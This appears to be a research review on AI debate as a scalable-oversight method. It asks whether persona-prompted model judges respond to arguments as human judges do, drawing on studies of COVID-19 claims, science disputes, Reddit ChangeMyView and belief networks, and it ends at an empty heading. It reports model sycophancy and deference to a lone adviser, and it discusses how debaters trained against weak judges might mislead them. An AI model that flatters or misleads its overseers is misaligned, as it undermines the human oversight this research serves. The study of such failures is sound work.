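The less flattering explanation is that GPT-4o relies on what it learned in training, even when given a persona. For example, one claim is that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those who feel ill. A real skeptic who has never read a study of viral loads must decide between two debaters who both sound well informed. GPT-4o was trained on extensive writing about the pandemic, probably including discussion of those studies. If it marks the claim "true" because it learned the answer in training, its verdict is accurate but doesn't simulate the skeptic's judgment.

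A judge that remembered the relevant studies would have had an advantage, because the debaters often appealed to conflicting evidence. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash look for methods of persuasion in the arguments. Both models detected an appeal to conflicting evidence in 67 percent of debates, far more often than any other method. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare.

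Yet knowledge alone can't explain the result, because the default GPT-4o judge had the same knowledge and did no better than people. It also did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, which must know considerably less. People and default judges of very different sizes all scored about 70 percent, which suggests that this may be roughly what a judge gets by siding with whoever argued better. Something in the persona prompt raised GPT-4o's score above that.

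The persona may have changed how much the model used outside knowledge. The default prompt casts it as an expert judge assessing a contest, which may keep it close to the arguments presented. A prompt that gives it a life and a set of opinions may lead it to use outside knowledge too, including facts that the person described doesn't know.

Because the claims resembled the survey questions, the personas' stated beliefs may also have suggested some verdicts, usually the right ones for mainstream personas and the wrong ones for skeptical personas. If those beliefs influenced the verdicts, mainstream personas should have been much more accurate than skeptical ones. Equal accuracy would mean that the model largely ignored the beliefs. The 78.5 percent figure combines both groups, so it can't show which happened.

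A third possible explanation, unrelated to anyone's beliefs, is that the model judges recognise unreliable sources from their links. In the debaters' pool of web sources, factual pages supported the true answer and misinformation supported the false one. The experimenters found factual pages easily but often had to search unreliable sites for the misinformation. Debaters cite their sources with links, so a model that recognises a disreputable site's address has a good clue to the right verdict before it considers the arguments. The persona prompt has stricter rules about source links, which direct the judge's attention to this clue. Testing a default judge with the same rules would show how much of the 8.7-point gap between the two model judges comes from the rules and how much from the persona.

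Which explanation is right matters for oversight as well as for imitation. The persona judges and the debaters were all GPT-4o, so the judge may have known as much about COVID-19 as the debaters did, whereas scalable oversight is meant for cases in which the judge knows less. If the extra accuracy came from recalling the answer, it would vanish on questions that only the debaters can answer. If it came from recognising bad websites, a debater with better sources could eliminate it. Carro and colleagues later found that weaker model judges failed to correct mistakes that people corrected through debate, which is some reason for caution about using model judges in place of people.

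Simulating people with persona judges may get harder as models improve. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models released since then know more and reason better. A persona judge built on one of them has more knowledge that the skeptic lacks, and must leave more of it unused to judge as the skeptic would.

### The choice of persona alone

Personas can also change a model's score a great deal without simulating any person, which is another reason not to read much into the persona judges' accuracy. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* on data from Netflix, where language models check other models' output against the company's guidelines. The checks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply handles a sensitive subject acceptably or whether a suggested title fits what the user asked for. The correct answer is whatever human annotators decided.

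The experimenters took 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset and told a leading proprietary model to adopt each one in turn, write brief reasoning in character and give an answer. Only the persona varied. They scored the answers by *macro-F1*, the average of a judge's score on the "yes" cases and its score on the "no" cases, each of which accounts for both false alarms and misses. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing on an even mix of cases scores about 0.5.

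On one task about sensitive content, persona scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. On a second task, checking suggested titles, they ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65, with most near 0.45. Without a persona, the same model scored between 0.51 and 0.52 on the second task, depending on how the prompt asked for reasoning. The typical persona therefore seems to have made the model worse at this task, although the persona tests may have used only some of the same questions. This fits the earlier finding by Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues that personas can damage a model's reasoning, and it makes the across-the-board improvement in the COVID-19 experiment look unusual.

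Dong and colleagues call their persona results preliminary. They suggest that many of a model's errors on subjective questions come from reasoning in the wrong style, and that a future system could learn to pick a suitable persona for each question. The range of scores is somewhat inflated, because the best of 1,500 personas owes part of its score to luck with the particular questions and would probably do less well on new ones. Choosing the persona on one set of questions and scoring it on another would show how much of its advantage lasts.

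Still, a high score means something different in this experiment than it does on claims about COVID-19. The correct answers here are the annotators' own, so a persona that scores well is good at predicting the annotators. But nobody modelled the 1,500 personas on those annotators. The highest-scoring persona could describe a person quite unlike any of them and still predict their answers more reliably than a careful biography would. A persona evidently does not need to resemble the people whose judgments a researcher wants to predict, and the COVID-19 results suggest that resemblance may not be sufficient either.

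The COVID-19 result is an average over many participants, so it can't be due to one lucky persona, and the Netflix result doesn't explain it. But the Netflix result does show that a persona can affect accuracy simply by changing the prompt, in ways that have little to do with the person it describes. Giving GPT-4o the personas of the wrong participants, with every other instruction unchanged, would test whether this happened in the COVID-19 experiment. If its accuracy stayed near 78 percent and its agreement with each participant stayed near 66 percent, each participant's own biography would have contributed no more than a stranger's.

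## Does debate change a persona judge's mind as it changes a person's?

Debate does not reliably change a persona judge's mind as it changes a person's, and with some models it has the opposite effect. Carro and colleagues recorded the verdicts of people and models before and after each debate. People who began with a false belief about the topic became more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, given the same false beliefs, became less accurate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved overall, but they also abandoned most of the correct answers they had started with, whereas people mostly kept theirs.

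### A debate about supersonic aircraft

The study, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, covers ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely. They include controlled nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. For each topic, the experimenters wrote one true and one false general belief, then a true and a false statement about each of ten subtopics, making 100 disputes in all.

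One subtopic under supersonic aircraft is American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research, then changed its priorities when it concluded that commercial supersonic flight was not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue the two sides over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. They write simultaneously, so neither sees the other's argument until the next round. Each debater must base its case on the general belief that matches its side, even if that belief contradicts its own knowledge. The experimenters feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful might defend the same position in different words.

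In the published example, one debater cites Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976, and a 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flights. The other says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and argues that the research never produced a reliable aircraft.

Human judges first chose between the two general beliefs, and this choice classified each judge as grounded or erroneous. They then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. They were told not to look anything up. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, some of whom discussed the debate in groups afterwards.

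Eight models judged the same disputes. Five were proprietary (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and three were small open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). The experimenters used belief injection to make about half the judges start out wrong. Each model read every debate twice, once with each side's argument first.

### People corrected more mistakes than they made

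In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3 percent) picked the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 percent) picked it afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. If debate had no effect, switches in each direction would be about equally common, so a split of 19 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests in the study).

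Most of the gain came from the 45 people who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, with 13 corrections and two new mistakes. No change within either belief group is statistically significant after the study's strict correction for multiple tests. Without that correction, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

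The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because these 45 people happened to start with very low accuracy. In the other human experiments, erroneous judges started between 30 and 38 percent. Two of those experiments also had people read a debate and answer alone before discussing it with others. Combining these two with the main experiment, using the published percentages, gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent overall and from 28.0 to 44.1 percent among the 143 erroneous judges. The true effect is therefore probably closer to 10 points overall and 16 points for erroneous judges, who still did no better than chance after the debate.

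A person might switch to the right answer without giving up the general belief behind the wrong one. To test for this, the experimenters had another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about a different one. After the debate about the ban, the question might be whether a Concorde accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers could probably infer the answer.

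Erroneous judges scored 31.3 percent on the original subtopic before the debate and 47.9 percent on the new one after it. Grounded judges went from 73.2 to 70.7 percent. Overall accuracy after the debate was 58.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 67, so these people may have been guessing. What people learn from a debate may carry over to related questions, but this experiment was too small to show it.

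### The models split

The table compares the people in the main debate experiment with the five proprietary models.

| Accuracy (%) | Erroneous, before | Erroneous, after | Grounded, before | Grounded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 26.8 | 89.9 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 7.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
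| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 20.2 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

Debate made grounded judges more accurate in every row. Only the erroneous judges test whether a model can stand in for a misinformed person, and their results differ by model. Debate raised their accuracy by 16.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is close to the combined human estimate, but lowered it by 11.1 points with GPT-5.2.

Claude's decline in the table could be chance (p = 0.13, even without a correction for multiple tests). But the accuracy of erroneous judges also fell, by 1.7 to 12.6 points, in seven further runs in which judges read a debate individually before voting or deliberating. The accuracy of grounded judges rose by 4.0 to 7.9 points. Most of these runs used Claude alone. Their prompts did not remind judges of their earlier answers, so the reminder in the single-judge debate prompt can't be the cause of the pattern.

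Debate's effect on a model's default judge, which has no assigned belief, does not reliably predict its effect on the model's persona judges. GPT-5.2 was the only model whose default judge became significantly more accurate after debate, rising from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Yet debate cut the already low accuracy of its judges with erroneous beliefs by two-thirds. The accuracy of Claude's default judge fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change just short of statistical significance.

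### Losing the right answers

Two judges can make the same net gain while changing different answers. We can use the published percentages to count how many wrong answers each kind of erroneous judge corrected and how many right answers it abandoned.

| Erroneous judges | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
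| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| GPT-4o | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Nine people are too few to support a percentage, but the result is similar when the human experiments are combined, with people abandoning 11 of 40 right answers. The five models together abandoned 91 of 113. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results in the accuracy table are most like people's, differ sharply from people in how often they abandon right answers.

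Debate seems to make persona judges drop answers that contradict their assigned belief. Grounded GPT-5.2 judges, whose general belief was true, began with 27 wrong answers and dropped 26 of them. Erroneous GPT-5.2 judges dropped most of their correct answers, which were the ones that contradicted their belief. Before the debate, persona judges already applied their beliefs more consistently than people did, and debate made the Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 judges even more consistent. In the other three models, erroneous judges dropped most of their original contradicting answers but gave a larger number of new ones.

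The rule that each debater must argue from a general belief may help explain why the models lost so many right answers. An erroneous judge has instructions to believe that no reliable supersonic aircraft exists, and to decide from that belief and the arguments alone. One debater argues from the same belief, while the other's case depends on Concorde having flown. If the judge follows its instructions, it should side with the first debater, however good the evidence for Concorde. A person with the same belief may never have thought about it much, and may remember Concorde once someone mentions it.

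If this explanation is right, the effect should be even clearer on a new subtopic, where the judge can apply the general belief but the debate gave it no specific arguments. This happened with Claude, whose erroneous judges fell from 14.6 to 5.6 percent and whose grounded judges rose from 88.9 to 96.5 percent when the question after the debate concerned a different subtopic. Letting the debaters argue without the rule would test the explanation more directly.

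### When there is only one adviser

Replacing people with Claude would have reversed the study's conclusion about which protocol helps the misinformed. Misinformed people became more accurate after debate, by 24.4 points, and less accurate after consultancy with a single adviser, by 3.1 points. The accuracy of misinformed Claude judges fell by 5.1 points after debate and rose by 10.0 after consultancy.

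That rise isn't evidence of good judgment. The adviser defended the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the rest, so a judge that always accepted its answer would score 50 percent. Under consultancy, the scores of both kinds of Claude judge moved towards 50 percent, rising from 11 to 21 percent for erroneous judges and falling from 92 to 75 percent for grounded ones. Carro and colleagues interpret this as deference to whoever is speaking. In a debate, the judge has no single speaker to defer to, and one of the two debaters always agrees with the judge's assigned belief.

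People also deferred to advisers. Of the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 18 abandoned a right answer and 16 corrected a wrong one, leaving accuracy at 48.8 percent. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the published session counts imply that people ended up agreeing with the adviser 73 percent of the time (78 percent for mainstream judges and 67 percent for skeptics).

The difference between the two groups was largest when a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started out right. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 46 of 76 such sessions, and skeptics in 25 of 64. This supports the suspicion that mainstream judges trusted the adviser too readily. Some skeptics seem to have kept the right answer because they distrusted experts in general.

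In both human studies, people changed their verdicts less often after debate than after consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the rates were 25 percent after debate and 43 percent after consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, they were 24 and 38 percent for mainstream judges, and 28 and 35 percent for skeptics. Claude's persona judges changed their verdicts less often than people did under both protocols but, like people, changed them less often after debate than after consultancy.

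The evidence that debate helps human judges more than consultancy does is weaker than it looks from the before-and-after figures. Different people took part in each experiment, and the consultancy group's initial accuracy was about ten points higher. Final accuracy was 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80.

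### Confidence moves in opposite directions

People became more confident after both protocols, but only debate made them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 after debate and from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy. Confidence still helped predict accuracy after a debate. People who had read one, including those who then discussed it in groups, answered correctly 61.3 percent of the time overall and 75 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 85.

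When proprietary models judged with an assigned belief, their confidence fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points after debate, for every model and both kinds of judge. The fall had little to do with whether the judge became more accurate. Erroneous Gemini 2.5 Pro judges became more accurate as their confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8, while erroneous GPT-5.2 judges became less accurate as theirs fell from 77.2 to 75.2. As default judges, the four models other than Claude had almost the same confidence after debate as before, which suggests that the fall comes from judging in an assigned role.

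The models may differ from people partly because they started with different levels of confidence. The people knew little about the topics and were barely more confident than someone guessing, so almost any information could raise their confidence. A model that starts at a confidence of 94 has little room to rise. But GPT-5.2's confidence fell while its verdicts moved further towards the assigned belief, which is hard to describe as growing conviction.

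Erroneous model judges also tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For the runs where judges went on to vote or deliberate, Carro and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The value was 0.83 to 0.89 for grounded judges and 0.10 to 0.37 for erroneous judges. An experimenter who kept only the erroneous judges' most confident verdicts would therefore discard many of the correct ones.

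Debate seems less likely to correct a mistake the more firmly a person holds it. Rahman and colleagues' participants corrected 61.5 percent of the wrong answers they held with low confidence, 50.0 percent of those held with moderate confidence and 33.3 percent of those held with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident people, though the difference could be due to chance. A prompt that only states a false belief, and produces a judge with a confidence of 80 or 90, doesn't simulate well a person who thinks the belief might be true. An obvious change to try is adding the person's own level of confidence to the prompt.

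### Small models and the order of arguments

None of the three open models became significantly more accurate after debate, with or without an assigned belief. Qwen's erroneous judges became more entrenched. With a stated belief, a demographic profile and persona capping combined, their accuracy fell from 30.7 to 4.1 percent, their confidence rose from 93.2 to 98.3, and they corrected no wrong answers.

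Gemma's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent even without an assigned belief. When Gemma was capped towards well-informed characters, its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 28.4 percent, while its average confidence stayed at about 94.

With a stated belief, the accuracy of Llama's erroneous judges rose from 25.2 to 32.5 percent after debate, and that of its grounded judges fell from 81.0 to 70.0 percent. These shifts could suggest that Llama is more responsive to opposing arguments, but much of the movement depended on which argument came first. The table shows accuracy after debate, averaged over the methods that included a stated belief. Claude was given only the stated belief.

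| Accuracy after debate (%) | Grounded, true side first | Grounded, true side second | Erroneous, true side first | Erroneous, true side second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.2 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama | 86.7 | 53.4 | 39.8 | 22.1 |
| Gemma | 71.6 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9 | 96.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

A judge that always picks the side presented first will be right half the time when each debate appears in both orders. If its erroneous version started at 25 percent accuracy and its grounded version at 80, both would move towards 50, just as if the arguments had persuaded them. Presenting debates in both orders keeps this preference from favouring either side but doesn't remove it, so the average can still make a judge look open-minded. Llama's erroneous judges improved only when the true side came first, so their apparent openness to the arguments is at least partly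 a preference for the first one.

The direction of this bias varies. An earlier paper from Carro's team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns and could respond to each other within a round. A model's sensitivity to order can also vary between experiments. Qwen2.5-7B was less sensitive to order than GPT-4o in Rahman and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy here depended heavily on order. Any experiment with a persona judge should therefore report results separately for each order.

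### Why the two studies disagree

Rahman and colleagues' persona judges outperformed people after debate, while Carro and colleagues' belief-injected judges ended much closer to human accuracy, averaging between 51 and 61 percent across the five proprietary models. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues didn't ask their persona judges for a verdict before the debate, so their accuracy figures can't show whether any judge changed its mind. Carro and colleagues gave half their judges a belief that points directly to the wrong answer, which keeps the average low. Their grounded judges scored between 93 and 100 percent.

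Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how firmly each prompt imposed its beliefs, since only Carro and colleagues told the judge to set its general knowledge aside. The best evidence that this matters comes from GPT-5.2, which improved as a default judge with no assigned belief but got worse as an erroneous one. It read the same debates in both roles, so its knowledge and the debaters' ability were the same each time.

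The judges' prior knowledge also matters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A human participant might learn from the debate that Concorde carried passengers. GPT-5.2 almost certainly had that information already, and its erroneous version was wrong only because of its instructions, so the debate could add little.

Earlier work supports this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates, and debate also helped model judges. Rahman and colleagues' set-up was partly similar, since their debaters could quote web sources that the judge couldn't open. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no information that the judge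 lacked.

The gap in ability between debater and judge may also affect how much debate helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little compared with asking the judge for an answer directly. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

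Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their default judges. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the open models too weak to evaluate Opus's arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they never varied the ability gap directly. It also doesn't fit well with Rahman and colleagues' results, in which debate beat consultancy even though GPT-4o was both debater and judge.

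In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, hearing both raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

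The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic had joined, and they treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and none of their judges had a persona. But their finding suggests a problem with telling a judge to ignore its general knowledge, as Carro and colleagues' prompt does. The judge then isn't allowed to check a debater's claim about Concorde in the easiest way, which is to recall whether Concorde flew.

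Both teams used GPT-4o as a judge, so giving it one team's beliefs and the other team's claims would help separate these explanations. If a firmly stated false belief about vaccines cancelled the persona judges' advantage on COVID-19 claims, the wording of the prompt would be largely responsible.

### Doubts about the test itself

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no domain expert checked them. In the supersonic example, the debater's own dates place the American ban three years before Concorde entered service, so it is unclear what "existing market" the ban constrained. The statement labelled false is also close to what happened, since the United States did fund the development of a supersonic airliner and Congress ended the funding in 1971. A well-informed judge could reasonably choose it. Such flaws can't easily explain why people and models responded differently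 to the same disputes, but they make every accuracy figure less certain.

The questions are also simpler than those scalable oversight is meant for. They are hard because few people know the facts, and they require little multi-step reasoning. The debaters argued fixed statements, whereas a debater in training could search for the false claims its judge is most likely to accept. The average over 100 prepared disputes may therefore understate how often such a debater could mislead its judge.

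The choice of topics may be the most serious limitation for persona judges. A participant who guessed wrong about exascale computers has little reason to resist a good argument, but someone who has refused vaccines for five years has more, and might respond to a debate more as Claude did. Rahman and colleagues' skeptics held firmer views and still improved by seven points, but their general beliefs often didn't determine which specific claims they accepted. Neither study tested people whose firm convictions pointed directly to the wrong answer, and a stubborn persona judge might imitate those people best.

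## Do simulated people respond to arguments as real people do?

Models are poor at predicting how a particular person will respond to an argument, and they do worse without information about what that person thought beforehand. Three studies from 2026 tested this with social media comments, forum replies and other people's opinions rather than debates. In each one, the researchers could compare a model's response with that of the person it was simulating.

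### Pairing each simulation with a person

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recruited 391 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. On each of three topics, participants rated a statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The topics were universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

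Six models then simulated each participant. The prompt contained the statement and comments the participant had seen, their starting rating and familiarity with the topic, and a profile with demographic details and the results of a short personality test. The model had to predict the participant's final rating and ranking.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error |
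|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's predictions leaned significantly in one direction. GPT-5 mini's predictions missed by 0.82 of a step on average, but they had almost no lean because errors in opposite directions balanced out. Such predictions could be good enough to estimate the average opinion after a debate, but not to identify who had changed their mind. Even the averages were less reliable within a single topic, where the researchers found differences that cancelled out across all three.

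A useful baseline for these models would be a simulator that ignored the comments and repeated each person's starting rating. Its average error would equal the average size of the changes in people's ratings. Since many people didn't change their ratings at all, this baseline might be hard to beat.

### Why the starting stance matters

Pohl and colleagues also removed the starting rating from the prompt. The models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, then update that guess after reading the comments. All six models guessed badly, giving too few strong opinions, and their final ratings were now all systematically wrong.

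This is partly because people's ratings don't change much after they read three comments, so a model can come close to the final rating by repeating the starting one. Good predictions from a real starting stance are therefore weak evidence that a model understands persuasion. But the result shows that a biography can't replace the stance. When the researchers kept the starting rating and removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both, the accuracy of the three models they tested didn't change in any consistent way.

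This may be because, apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers, no demographic or personality trait had a noticeable association with how real people's ratings changed. Some models' simulated changes nonetheless varied with such traits: GPT-5.2's with ethnicity and education, and Claude Opus 4.6's with how agreeable the person was. However, the researchers avoided topics closely tied to people's identities, so a profile might be more useful for topics such as vaccines or gun control.

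These findings suggest that giving each persona judge a real person's first verdict on the specific claim would be an easy way to improve the debate experiments. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both recorded such verdicts from their human participants but did not include them in the prompts. The model therefore had to generate the judge's starting view, which is the step that failed in Pohl and colleagues' experiment.

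Starting from a person's real stance may not keep a simulation accurate over a long exchange. Each round after the first begins with the opinions the model produced in the previous round, so errors could accumulate. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift*, but they tested only single updates, so it remains a prediction. An experimenter could check for it in a debate by asking both people and persona judges for a verdict after every round.

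### Small steps towards the middle

Even with the real starting ratings, the models put too many people in the neutral position and too few at the extremes, with minor exceptions. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by a single step, whereas people tended either to keep their rating or to change it by more than one step.

The frequent changes on the five-point scale could be consistent with the debate experiments, in which Claude's persona judges changed their verdicts less often than people. The scale records small shifts that a choice between two statements does not. A judge that moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" has changed its rating but would still give the same verdict. A model that makes many small shifts and few large ones could therefore change its ratings more often than people do, yet change its verdicts less often.

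The third shared error was in ranking the comments. Pohl and colleagues compared each model's ranking with its participant's using Kendall's tau:

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs**

Three comments make three pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The six models' average scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so their rankings were essentially unrelated to those of the people they were simulating.

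Another person might not have matched a participant's ranking any better. The participants disagreed so much that most comments had a similar average rank, and no fixed ranking could have matched many of the participants' rankings. But the models ranked the same comments highly whichever participant they were simulating, so at the least, the profiles failed to make the simulated participants disagree as real people do. Comparing pairs of people who read the same comments would show how much of an individual's ranking is predictable.

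The wording of the statement was another source of error. Half the participants saw each statement in a negative form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). Gemini 3 Flash's simulated support fell by 0.54 points when the statement favoured a basic income but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. Experiments with true-or-false claims could have the same problem, and showing persona judges each claim in both forms would reveal it.

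### Replies that changed a poster's view

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive marks it with a delta, which gives researchers a record of real changes of mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair made up of two replies to the same post, one that earned a delta and one that did not. Eight models, in the role of the poster, read every reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

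Half the replies had earned a delta, so a coin toss would match the posters' decisions 50 percent of the time. The models matched them 54 to 59 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55.

The test is hard, partly because the models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post itself. Some replies without a delta may also have helped to change the poster's mind later in the conversation. Human strangers given the same post and reply might not predict the delta much better, but the study didn't test this. Still, it shows that current methods, given someone's stated opinion and reasons, can't reliably predict which arguments will persuade them.

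Chen and colleagues also looked at which features of a post or reply were associated with a change of view. In the odds ratios below, a figure above 1 means that a change of view was more likely when the feature was present.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
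| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99* | 1.16 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

*Not statistically significant.

People and models both favoured long replies with links. The most important difference was in vocabulary, a rough measure of whether a reply introduces new material. People were more often persuaded by replies that used different words from the original post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to its wording. If persona judges share the models' preference, debaters trained against them might learn to rework the words of the claim when a human judge would have wanted a new argument. These are only associations, though, and a long reply may succeed because its author had more to say.

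Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42 percent of people and 24 percent of models, but there were only about 60 of them. The comparison is more reliable for the roughly 900 replies that combined reasoning, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as professional expertise. These persuaded 57 percent of people and 66 percent of models. How well models matched people did not clearly differ between posts about facts, values and policies.

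### Asking in the first or third person

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with one change to the prompt. The model was now an outside observer, predicting whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind than they had reported when playing the poster.

The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of replies when prompted in the first person, but predicted success for only about 20 percent when prompted in the third. It gave the same answer under both prompts just 41 percent of the time. The third-person prompt therefore made people appear much harder to persuade, but the model's agreement with the real posters about whether they were persuaded barely changed, from 54 to 53 percent.

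The researchers suggest that the first-person prompt encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. The third-person prompt may instead bias models toward predicting too few deltas. Most replies on the real forum don't earn a delta, so a model has good reason to expect few, but the researchers built this dataset so that half the replies were successful.

Persona judges normally play the person directly, as in the first-person prompt. This may help explain why Claude's persona judges deferred to a lone adviser in consultancy. Running persona judges with both prompts would be an easy way to find out how much of their open-mindedness comes from playing the role.

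### Following the group

People also change their minds when they learn what others think. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 participants in an earlier social network experiment. Each participant rated how far they believed a statement about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. They then chose whom to follow in later rounds. Twelve open models repeated these steps as "digital twins", with each participant's demographic details and personality scores in the prompt.

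The twins didn't receive the participant's starting rating, and they guessed it poorly. The best model's guesses had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real ratings. Models that reason before answering gave the statements much lower belief ratings than people did, averaging 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.3. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so some of these models may have identified them as false. That would make them more accurate about the statements but less faithful as simulations of people, as may also have happened with the persona judges in the COVID-19 debates.

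The twins conformed more than people did. To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's starting rating and the average rating of the people they saw, then correlated it with the change in that participant's rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, and eight of those 11 differences were statistically significant.

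Some of this correlation comes from the arithmetic, because the gap and the change are both calculated by subtracting the starting rating. If a model's starting rating is partly random and its next rating is closer to its usual answer, the gap and the change will correlate even if other opinions have no effect on the model. The researchers used a setting that makes models' answers more random, which would increase this effect. Having the twins rate each statement twice without seeing other opinions would show how much of the correlation it explains.

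*DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark of ordinary group discussions, also suggests that models conform too much. It compared 20 human groups with groups simulated by the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.33 points in the simulated groups and by 0.11 in the human ones.

The twins did better at choosing whom to follow, and the average opinion of the people they chose correlated strongly with that of the people the participants chose. But both chose from the same list, so their choices were bound to look alike whenever the opinions on it leaned one way. Compared with real participants, the twins also tended to follow people whose opinions were further from their own, which suggests that shared opinions mattered less in their choices.

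### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

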